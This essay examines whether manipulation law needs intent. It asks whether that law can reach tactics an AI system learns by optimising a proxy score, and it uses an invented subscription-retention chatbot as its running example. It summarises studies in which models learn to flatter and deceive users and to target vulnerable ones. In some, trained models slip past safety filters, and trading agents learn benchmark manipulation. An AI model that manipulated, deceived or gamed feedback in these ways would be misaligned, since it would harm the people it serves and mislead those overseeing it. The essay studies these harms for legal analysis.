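# Does the law of manipulation require intent, and can it reach manipulation that an AI system learned by itself?

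## What does it mean to manipulate someone, and where does intent come in?

Manipulation is a way of getting people to do things without giving them good reasons to do them. Consumer law forbids some forms of it to sellers, securities law to traders, and the European Union's AI Act to those who put AI systems on the market or use them professionally. Some of these laws apply only to people who meant to manipulate, while others consider a practice's effect on its targets or on prices. This difference matters more now that companies train software to maximise sales, engagement or trading profit, because such software can manipulate people in ways that nobody designed or wanted.

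In an invented example, a company sells a monthly subscription, and a chatbot called the retention assistant responds when a subscriber asks to cancel. The company's engineers trained it on a single score, which is one point if the person is still paying 30 days later and zero otherwise. Nobody told it how to keep people. It tried many kinds of reply over many thousands of conversations, and each round of training made the replies that scored well more frequent. Some of what it learned is unobjectionable, such as offering a cheaper plan to people who complain about the price. But it also learned that subscribers who mention living alone tend to stay if it tells them that it will miss them. No engineer wrote that line, no manager asked for it, and nobody at the company has yet read the conversations in which it appears.

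The assistant is an optimiser, a system whose behaviour has been selected, through training or repeated testing, because it scores well on a measured objective. The score is a proxy reward because the company wants customers who are glad to stay, and a payment on day 30 only approximates that. Emergent manipulation is manipulative behaviour that an optimiser learns because it scores well, without any human intending it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case, in which a recommender system that maximises engagement might draw users into a long video series that they keep watching because of the time they have already spent on it. How often real systems learn such behaviour is an empirical question, but *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) already reports evidence that generative models sometimes mislead users without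 anyone having designed them to.

Consider a lonely subscriber who keeps paying because a chatbot said it would miss her. The company certainly meant her to keep paying, but every subscription business wants that of its customers, including the honest ones, so this intent can't be what makes the conduct manipulative. Nobody intended to keep her by that means, and most of the difficulty comes from that missing intent.

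### The ladder of mental states

Criminal lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. *Borden v. United States*, a 2021 U.S. Supreme Court case about sentences for illegal gun possession, lists four in descending order: purpose (meaning intent), knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The plurality opinion takes its definitions from the Model Penal Code, a template that American legislatures have drawn on. According to the definitions quoted in The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*, a person acts purposefully if she "consciously desires" a result, and knowingly if she is aware that it is "practically certain to follow", whether or not she wants it. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". A negligent person, in the paraphrase of the legal news site SCOTUSblog, should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't. For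 both recklessness and negligence, criminal law also requires a gross deviation from accepted standards. Civil negligence usually requires only a failure to take reasonable care, and most of the law of manipulation is civil. Some liability requires no guilty state of mind at all.

| Mental state | What it would require of the assistant's maker |
|---|---|
| Intent | Someone set up the training so that the assistant would play on loneliness, or found it doing so and kept it for that reason |
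| Knowledge | Someone knew that the assistant was doing this, or was practically certain to, and let it run, perhaps with regret |
| Recklessness | Someone saw a serious risk that the 30-day score would teach it such tactics, and released it anyway |
| Negligence | Nobody saw the risk, but a reasonably careful maker would have, for instance by reading a sample of conversations |
| None | Nothing; it is enough that the assistant did it |

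A maker can go from not knowing about a manipulative tactic to intending it without changing its software. Suppose a subscriber's daughter writes in to complain about a tactic the assistant learned. Once a manager reads the letter, at least one person at the company knows about the tactic. If the manager then looks at the retention figures and decides to leave things as they are, it is hard to deny that someone intends the tactic, although nobody did when the assistant learned it.

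The word "someone" in the table leaves open whose state of mind counts. The engineer chose the score and may know very well that optimisers find unwelcome ways to raise it, but never meets a customer. The manager sees retention rise but doesn't see the conversations. Support staff read the complaints without knowing what the engineers rewarded. The company is a legal person with no mind, so courts have to rely on attribution, the rules that treat one actor's conduct or state of mind as another's. It is not obvious that those rules allow a court to combine what different employees knew if no single employee knew all of it.

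The remaining possibility is that the system itself has the intent. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of intent for software. The one Carroll and colleagues use depends on whether the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective. They insist that attributing intent to the system in this way does not reduce its designers' responsibility.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception

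Whether manipulation requires intent depends on what manipulation is, and writers usually define it by comparing it with rational persuasion, coercion and deception. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define rational persuasion as offering people reasons that they can evaluate. The assistant persuades when it points out that the subscriber used the service on twenty days last month and that a cheaper plan exists. Coercion constrains people's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants. The assistant would coerce the subscriber if it threatened to delete ten years of family photographs when she left. Deception plants a false belief, such as that the contract still has a year to run.

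Manipulation includes much that fits none of these descriptions, such as guilt trips, flattery, nagging and playing on fear. Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does too.

"I will miss you" may be a lie if nothing in the software misses anybody. But the assistant could just as well have learned to remind the subscriber that she finds the evenings hardest, and to ask what she will do with them now. That would exploit the same vulnerability without saying anything false, so a law confined to false statements would cover only the first message.

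Manipulation is harder to distinguish from persuasion, because appealing to someone's feelings isn't enough to make an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, mentions graphic pictures of what smoking does, moral appeals that ask people to imagine themselves in another's place, and dressing up for a job interview. All of these influence people without argument, but few of us would call them manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Some say that manipulation bypasses or damages reasoning, others that it tricks people into faulty beliefs or feelings, and others that it is pressure too weak to count as coercion. Shlomo Cohen, among others, thinks that no definition will cover every case and that influences are only more or less like the clear cases of manipulation.

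Recent work on AI uses simpler definitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone in order to achieve a goal, without that person's full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes it as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. Both definitions include an aim. Read literally, "deliberately" would exclude what the retention assistant does, unless software can deliberate.

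### Must a manipulator mean it?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, manipulators act "intentionally and covertly", and they target and exploit weak points in how a person makes decisions. An influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it by trying. Their best argument is that people who discover they were manipulated feel played, because they did not understand at the time why they were acting as they did. If we know about an influence, we can weigh it and discount it like anything else. The account also neatly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open.

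But some manipulation happens in the open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike's pressure can work even if Janice sees exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues reply that someone like Mike is usually trying to work covertly and failing to hide it, and that strictly speaking manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware. Klenk answers that whether manipulation took place would then depend on how alert the victim was, and that the natural remedy would be to educate the public, when it should be to restrain manipulators. This seems right. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points to websites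 that make cancelling a subscription so tiresome that people give up. Their customers often know what the websites are doing.

It is unclear whether anything about the retention assistant is hidden in the relevant sense. The subscriber can tell that the chatbot is trying to keep her subscribed, but not that she is seeing a particular sentence because it worked on other lonely people. Even if that counts as covert, the definition also requires that the influence be exerted "intentionally", and no person aimed at her loneliness, since the training process did the targeting.

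Other philosophers think manipulation requires an aim but not secrecy. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. On his view, manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of these ideals, as Iago does when he provokes a jealousy in Othello that the facts don't support. One argument for this view is that the same words can be innocent or manipulative depending on the speaker's aim. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which may be a fair complaint or part of a guilt trip. The view also avoids counting honest mistakes as manipulation, at least if we judge what falls short of the ideals by what the influencer believes, as Noggle did. A friend who scares you away from a sound investment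 because she sincerely believes it's a fraud has given you bad advice but hasn't manipulated you.

A common practice on large websites counts against this view. In an A/B test, the owner of a site shows different designs to different visitors and compares the results. Some tools then install the winning design automatically, according to a report by the designer Harry Brignull that Klenk (2024) discusses. The winner may be a dark pattern, an interface that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. The owner wanted sales, did not try to mislead anyone, and may not have looked at the page, but her customers see the same page they would have seen if a con artist had designed it. One can insist that this isn't manipulation because nobody intended it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists that answer for algorithms generally, but says many readers will probably find it unappealing.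 The retention assistant is the same case, except that it has far more variants to choose from and can talk to customers.

Even between humans, manipulation may not require an aim to mislead. According to the encyclopedia, Marcia Baron requires only that manipulators aim to get the other person to do what they want and are reckless about how they do it. They need not be aware of having that aim. Kate Manne imagines a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne's description makes it plausible that Joan still manipulates them. The example is of limited help with software, because Joan has a mind that can hold an unacknowledged motive, and we suspect her of having one.

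Klenk's own account goes further in Baron's direction. For him, a manipulator uses some method to try to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have to do so. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness, but later preferred "indifference", because manipulators often plan with great care and are careless only about this. Manipulation in this sense combines something like intent about the end with disregard about the means, which describes the retention assistant's maker rather well. It differs from negligence in the legal sense, which depends on a risk and a standard of reasonable precaution.

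The account is attractive because it explains so much with a single idea. It covers both Mike, who wants Janice to stay at home and doesn't care whether his sighing shows her a reason to, and the site owner, who wants sales and doesn't care how the winning page gets them. Klenk also reads "aim" in terms of function, so a "watch next" button can be manipulative if its function is to keep people watching and does not include revealing reasons. He sketches a test that compares what a system put to a person with what it would have put to her if the aim had been to reveal reasons. A reply to our subscriber with that aim would have set out what she uses, what she pays and what she would lose, and would not have mentioned missing her.

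A legislator could not simply copy Klenk's definition into a prohibition, because it also covers acceptable influence. A parent who gets a small child into a coat by turning it into a game wants the coat on and isn't trying to show the child the reasons for wearing it. Klenk accepts that such parents manipulate, and adds that they are often right to. That is consistent, but it means that calling something manipulation no longer implies that it is wrong, so some other test has to distinguish the parent from the chatbot. He also admits that his view risks classing all generative AI as manipulative, which would blur the line between its legitimate and illegitimate uses. A good deal of ordinary advertising might also count as manipulative.

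Pepp and co-authors argue in "Manipulative Machines" that manipulation does not require intent. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) is their short version of the paper. They imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos that will interest people, and measures interest by viewing time. After some training, the algorithm shows users extremist propaganda along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic and others are appalled, but both groups keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this, so it seems wrong to say that the engineer manipulated them, but it also seems wrong to say that nobody and nothing did.

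However, removing intent from the definition without adding anything makes it too broad. Daniel is three months sober and has left a relationship built on drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he is overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him. Pepp and co-authors therefore add a condition. Behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency helps explain why the behaviour is there. The effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way. The propaganda, however, is on the screen because it keeps people watching more than they would rationally have chosen to. Similarly, training kept the assistant's line because it worked, which would be true even if the whole company were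 horrified to learn of it.

This condition is the most useful idea in the debate for anyone concerned with optimisers, because it distinguishes an accident from a learned tactic without examining anyone's mental state. But it counts too much as manipulation. Newborns cry in a way that adults find very hard to ignore, presumably because crying moved adults to act before they had thought about it. The effect explains the behaviour and largely bypasses deliberation, but few parents would call a baby manipulative. One could reply that the parents have excellent reasons to respond. In that case, whether something is manipulative depends partly on the quality of people's reasons, and the account needs more detail about that.

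The Stanford entry groups Pepp and co-authors with those who think that technologies manipulate only in a looser sense of the word. Their own summary makes a stronger claim, that algorithms "really can manipulate people" and that the algorithm itself is the manipulator. It does not follow that the algorithm should be held responsible for the result, and they put the duty of precaution on the companies that release such systems. The Stanford entry also describes a related view, that an algorithm is manipulative because its designer took too little care to keep it from manipulating, which in legal terms is something like negligence.

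A legislature can therefore decide who is liable for manipulation without settling who did the manipulating. Existing laws assign liability in quite different ways. The table gives the main rule for each body of law.

| Body of law | Purpose | Knowledge or recklessness | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal consumer protection | Not required | Matters for some penalties | Yes, actual or likely |
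| EU law on unfair commercial practices | Not required | Not required | Yes, actual or likely |
| Dark-pattern rules in the EU and US states | Usually not required | Usually not required | Yes |
| US securities law on manipulation | Yes | Recklessness is enough in most courts | Not enough alone |
| EU law on market abuse | Mostly not required | Required for some forms | Yes, actual or likely |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Partly, and the wording is open to dispute | Not required | Yes |

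## Do AI systems learn to manipulate when nobody wants them to?

The retention assistant is a thought experiment, and it matters little to the law unless real training produces such behaviour. Researchers have tested whether it does with chatbots and trading algorithms, and OpenAI has described an episode in a product that hundreds of millions of people were using. Together, this evidence makes a good case that training can produce such behaviour. It is much less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory, partly because outsiders rarely see how companies train their systems.

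### How a score produces a tactic

Training made the retention assistant's high-scoring replies more frequent. A new tactic can appear only if the system varies its behaviour. A chatbot does this by default because it chooses its words partly at random, and over many conversations it will produce replies nobody would have thought to request. In the simplest kind of training, engineers keep the successful replies, discard the rest and train the model to imitate the ones they kept.

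Some invented numbers show how quickly this can work. Suppose 30% of lonely subscribers stay after an ordinary reply and 40% stay if the assistant says it will miss them, which it does at first in one of every thousand replies. If each round of training reproduces replies in proportion to their success, the odds of a "miss you" reply rise by a factor of 40/30 every round. After 24 rounds, half of all replies to lonely subscribers use the line, and after 48 almost all of them do. The speed depends on how often the line works, not why, so an offer of a cheaper plan with the same success rate would spread just as fast.

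The trouble arises because a person produces the score. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, argue that training a system to maximise a reward gives it an incentive to influence the source of that reward by any available means. If the source is a subscriber deciding whether to leave, her moods, habits and false beliefs all affect the score. "Incentive" is a figure of speech here, since the system need not want anything for training to make it produce more of whatever keeps her subscribed.

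Training won't always find such a tactic. The system has to produce it occasionally by chance, and the rest of the training must not penalise it more than the score rewards it. There also have to be enough conversations to distinguish the tactic's effect from random variation. By a common statistical rule of thumb, it takes about 34,000 conversations with each of two replies to detect reliably that one of them raises retention from 30% to 31%. That is feasible for a large streaming service but not for a local gym, which will never have that many cancellations.

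The engineer can do her job competently without knowing any of this. She sees the average score, which rises the same way whether cheaper plans or appeals to loneliness are responsible. To find out which, she has to read conversations, and the revealing ones may be rare. If 2% of subscribers are lonely, someone who reads fifty conversations at random has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none of theirs.

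### Learning whom to target

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to treat such a minority differently. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave the model's replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers retrained the model on these ratings, let it talk to more users, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. They used about 128,000 different opening situations and never instructed the model to deceive anyone.

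Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations that resembled therapy, the simulated users wanted to do things like return to drugs and rewarded encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. In another setting, the model's ticket-booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through or to ask whether they really wanted to make the trip. In a third, it learned to agree with political opinions, however extreme.

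In these first runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for therapy, since many people who seek it would rather hear an uncomfortable truth. So the researchers split the therapy users into a susceptible group and a group that rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice.

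Even such a small group can affect what a model learns. Suppose encouragement gains one point with a susceptible user and loses one with anybody else. A model that encouraged everyone would lose an average of 0.96 points per conversation, and training would soon stop it. A model that encouraged only the susceptible 2% would gain an average of 0.02 points, but it would have to tell the two groups apart to do so.

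Identifying vulnerable users was fairly easy in the experiment because their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result was the same when the researchers removed the explicit hint, as long as something in the text still distinguished the groups. Real vulnerability is probably harder to detect, but people tell chatbots a lot about themselves, and our subscriber has already mentioned that she lives alone.

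The obvious safeguards did not stop the manipulation. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, but the model kept encouraging harmful plans even as it did better on safety tests. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The booking assistant then stopped lying about its bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely changed from those of the original model, and did not change at all when 2% of users were susceptible. A maker could run these tests, read a sample of conversations and sincerely report that nothing was wrong.

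The researchers also let one model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and quite often it was openly willing to deceive her for that purpose. This can't simply be read as a confession of intent, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrived at its answer. The researchers decline to draw a firm conclusion from it.

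The main limitation is that no real person took part. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad advice, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. The researchers also acknowledge that one further setting, in which users made a harmful choice and then enjoyed the result, was unrealistic. The models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make learned manipulation more effective. This is plausible, but their attempts at training over longer conversations were too unstable to show it.

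### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did use real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of making language models more helpful. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to get high predicted ratings. The developers want correct answers, but they reward the model for answers that the second model predicts a busy person would approve.

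The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. They then hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students who could program to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more money for correct judgements. After the models were trained, the judges approved of their work more often, by between 6 and 14 percentage points depending on the setting, but the work was hardly more correct. The judges accepted wrong answers about the stories 65% of the time, up from 41% before the training, and wrong programs 48% of the time, up from 30%. A second version of the story experiment found a similar rise.

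The model trained to answer questions learned to make up statistics that sounded authoritative. The one trained to write programs learned to write tangled code that passed the few simple tests a judge was likely to try but failed harder ones. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check their own models are also human judges and may be misled in the same way.

But this experiment has a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked its code and found that the training software had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500. They estimate that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted the ratings never received the stories. Training could therefore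 reward answers only for sounding right. When they reran the original set-up, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

When the critics repaired one of the two story settings, the result reversed, with accuracy rising from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying near 50% as in the original. But they also moved to a newer model and changed how it reasoned, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repair. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They did not repeat the human study, and they looked only briefly at the programming task, where the software had also cut off around a third of the problems. According to the critics, the original authors replied that limited information was part of the design, because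 human judges have limited information too.

These critics accept that AI systems can learn to manipulate people. Carroll also co-led the experiment on targeting susceptible users, and all three write that optimising for user feedback has already misled people in real products. But they doubt that ordinary training on paid raters' judgements has this effect, and they seem to be right that Wen and colleagues' evidence for it is weak.

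Lawyers, though, need to know whether a system can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it, and an unnoticed mistake in the training code is one way that can happen. The critics report that the original researchers did not know their starting model answered B in 88.5% of cases, and a company in a hurry could easily miss something similar. The mistake matters more for deciding how much to blame the maker, since a bug that a reasonable check would have caught starts to look like negligence.

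### Competing for customers and votes

A business is more likely to train a chatbot on sales than on story questions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. An audience of twenty characters, all played by another language model, compared two messages at a time and picked one. One training method had the models imitate the winning messages, and a second also had them learn to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful and used a separate model, GPT-4o, to check their messages against the source material.

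The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with the audience's comments.

| Problem flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
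| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The abstract gives these results as relative increases, which sound much larger. Its most striking figure, 188.6% more disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's rise from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but in the detailed results the first figure is Llama's and the second is Qwen's. Still, nine of the ten comparisons showed an increase. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. Even a small percentage of a very large number of sales messages can mislead many customers.

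It is less clear that the falsehoods won the audience over. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Perhaps buyers like specific pitches, and a small model that tries to be specific makes more things up. The false detail would then be a by-product of a style that sells. Qwen's sales results fit this explanation, since it misrepresented products more often than before but barely won more customers. This matters for the test Pepp and co-authors proposed, under which behaviour is manipulative only if its tendency to bypass people's reason helps explain why the behaviour is there.

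El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. So the gains in persuasiveness with simulated customers carried over to humans. In this comparison, El and Zou did not examine whether people preferred the misleading pitches in particular.

### Two cases from real products

About half a year after Williams and colleagues published their warning about thumbs-up ratings, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according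 to OpenAI.

The fullest explanation is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT-4o update combined several changes, one of which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the user ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company had admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

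The mechanism described above operated here in one of the world's most widely used AI products, and according to OpenAI, nobody wanted the result. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe any experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The behaviour was also only partly manipulative in the sense relevant to the retention assistant. Telling people that their bad ideas are good is a way to win approval without giving them reasons, but the model was not steering them towards a purchase.

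The episode also shows that a designer can have some warning of a problem and still be far from knowing about it. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company's pre-launch tests did not include one for it. The tests it did run had good results, as did a trial with a small number of users, but some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The company weighed their unease against the good results, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

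OpenAI noticed within days because the change affected so many users at once and was easy to see. If training on the same ratings had made the model flatter only the most suggestible 2% of users, probably no one would have noticed so quickly.

The other case looks much closer to the retention assistant. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps reply when people say goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion, and then say it was leaving. They collected 200 final replies from each of six popular apps and judged which were emotionally manipulative. In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. Some companions complained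 that the user was leaving too soon, while others claimed to need the user or described grabbing the user's arm.

These messages keep people talking. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, the researchers' own chatbot answered a goodbye either neutrally or with one of five manipulative lines. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages after a neutral reply, and 3.6 after the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left. Curiosity drove the effect, as did anger for some of the other lines, but people did not report staying because they were enjoying themselves. Three quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative line repeated that they wanted to go.

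This study doesn't show whether the apps learned the lines or someone wrote them. A developer may have instructed the companions to be clingy, or a user may have written a possessive character on an app that allows it. A language model might also produce such lines because it was trained on a lot of romantic fiction. Or the company may have trained the model to lengthen sessions, which reinforced lines like "please don't leave" because they kept users talking. Each of these causes could produce the same message, and the researchers leave the question of how the behaviour arises to future work.

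De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish as a sign that a company's design intent shapes what its app does. That may be true, but Flourish is also a public benefit corporation and was the only one of the six without paid extras, so it had less reason to reward long sessions. A company that doesn't profit from keeping people online is unlikely to instruct its chatbot to stop them from leaving, and equally unlikely to train it on a score that would teach it to do so. Outsiders would need the training records and the chatbot's instructions to tell the two explanations apart, and they do not normally have them.

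### Trading at a loss to move a price

In financial markets the score is usually money, and there is less doubt about what the makers want. A trading algorithm that maximises profit is doing what its owner asked for, but it can also find illegal ways to make a profit.

Many contracts depend on a benchmark, a reference price calculated from actual trades. One common benchmark is the volume-weighted average price, which is the total paid for a stock over some period divided by the number of shares traded. Suppose a trader has agreed to sell a million shares at that average. Other people trade 100,000 shares at $10 each. The trader then buys 50,000 more at an average of $10.30, although they are worth only $10 each, and loses $15,000. This would look incompetent to someone who saw only the purchases. But they raise the average to $10.10, so the trader receives an extra $100,000 for the million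 shares.

Gabriel Rauterberg, a law professor at the University of Michigan, worked with Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman to test whether an algorithm would discover this by itself. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg 2025) summarises the results. The team built a simulated exchange where traders submit orders to buy and sell, as on a modern stock market, and gave one learning agent a contract whose value depended on the benchmark. The agent's only reward was profit. They trained two versions of the agent with different methods, one that chooses from a fixed list of actions and one that chooses from a continuous range. Both versions learned to trade heavily at a loss to move the benchmark, and both made more on the contract than they lost on the trades.

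Rauterberg thinks a person who did this deliberately would plausibly have committed unlawful manipulation, though whether the owner of such an algorithm has done so is a harder question of securities law. The results also suggest that complaints from other traders would not reveal the conduct. As a group, the other traders in the simulation gained because the agent overpaid them. The losers were outsiders on the other side of benchmark contracts, who may never look at the trades.

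The simulation in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, a working paper by Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), favored manipulation in two ways. The researchers gave the agent a large position that made manipulation worthwhile, although real traders often hold such positions too. The other traders followed simple fixed strategies and did not learn, so they could not adapt to the agent's behavior.

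*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) examines when an algorithm will find a manipulative strategy. It simulated a market in which manipulating the price can be profitable, and compared a learning agent with a statistical method that was given the correct form of the market model. When prices were moderately volatile, the agent found profitable manipulation from quite limited data and did better than the statistical method. When prices were very volatile, neither found it. A trader's effect on the price, like a chatbot's effect on retention, has to be large enough to detect amid the noise.

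Conditions on real exchanges may well be suitable for algorithms to learn spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel so that others misjudge supply or demand. *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) described a model that predicts when a learning algorithm will take up spoofing. Applied to Nasdaq data, the model indicated that conditions there favour it. This is evidence about the market and does not show that any algorithm has learned to spoof.

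Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have shown in simulations that trading algorithms can also learn to collude, keeping their profits high without communicating. Nobody intends that either, but collusion is a different wrong from manipulation because its harm comes from traders not competing with each other.

None of these market studies identifies a real firm whose algorithm learned by itself to manipulate, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. As Rauterberg notes, researchers who work with historical data see the transactions but not the strategy behind them, and a purchase at a loss looks the same whether it came from bad luck, a dishonest trader or an algorithm that had learned that taking the loss could be profitable.

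## Does consumer protection law care what the seller intended?

A regulator who wanted to stop the retention assistant would probably start with consumer protection law, which covers most of what a business does to win and keep customers. Regulators in the United States and the European Union do not have to show that the seller meant to mislead or pressure anyone. But the seller's state of mind can affect whether customers get refunds, how much the company pays in penalties, and whether its managers must pay anything personally.

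### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) summarises the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception. Under that statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does about a product or service.

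Liability for deception does not depend on what the seller intended. In 1991 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled against Kraft over advertisements saying that each of its cheese slices was made from five ounces of milk. The FTC found that the advertisements implied a slice contained as much calcium as the milk, although processing removes about 30% of the calcium. In *FTC v. Bay Area Business Council* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled against telemarketers who had sold debit cards to people who thought they were getting credit cards. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, cites both cases for the rule that a company's motive is irrelevant to liability for deception. Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, considers the rule well settled.

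Unfairness has a different test, which Congress wrote into the Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The pest-control company Orkin promised customers a fixed annual fee for as long as they renewed, then raised the fee on about 207,000 contracts. Orkin argued that Section 5 did not cover a breach of contract without fraud or deception. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1988 because the customers had suffered a real and unjustified loss.

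*FTC v. Neovi* (2010) is closer to the problem of learned conduct. Neovi ran a website where anyone could create and send cheques, and fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' bank accounts. Neovi took no part in the frauds, but the court held that it had caused the injury, which was a predictable consequence of how it ran the site. A company that trains a chatbot on a retention score could face the same argument. But Neovi had received many complaints and kept going, so the case doesn't settle what happens when a company has had no warning.

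FTC staff, who published a report on dark patterns in 2022, applied these principles to AI in a 2023 blog post. They expressed concern about companies using generative AI in ways that "deliberately or not" steer people unfairly or deceptively into harmful decisions. They wrote that manipulation can be unlawful when it causes people to act against their own goals. The post isn't law, but its position follows naturally from the cases.

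Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, as Sayyed points out, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Making a subscriber feel guilty about cancelling would therefore rarely be enough, and the FTC would rely instead on the money she kept paying.

### Refunds, penalties and managers

An order to stop is the easiest remedy to get, because the FTC needs to prove only the violation. Until 2021, it could often get money back for consumers almost as easily by suing directly in federal court under Section 13(b) of the Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorise such payments. Since then, the FTC has depended mainly on Section 19, which is harder to use when conduct breaches Section 5 but no more specific rule.

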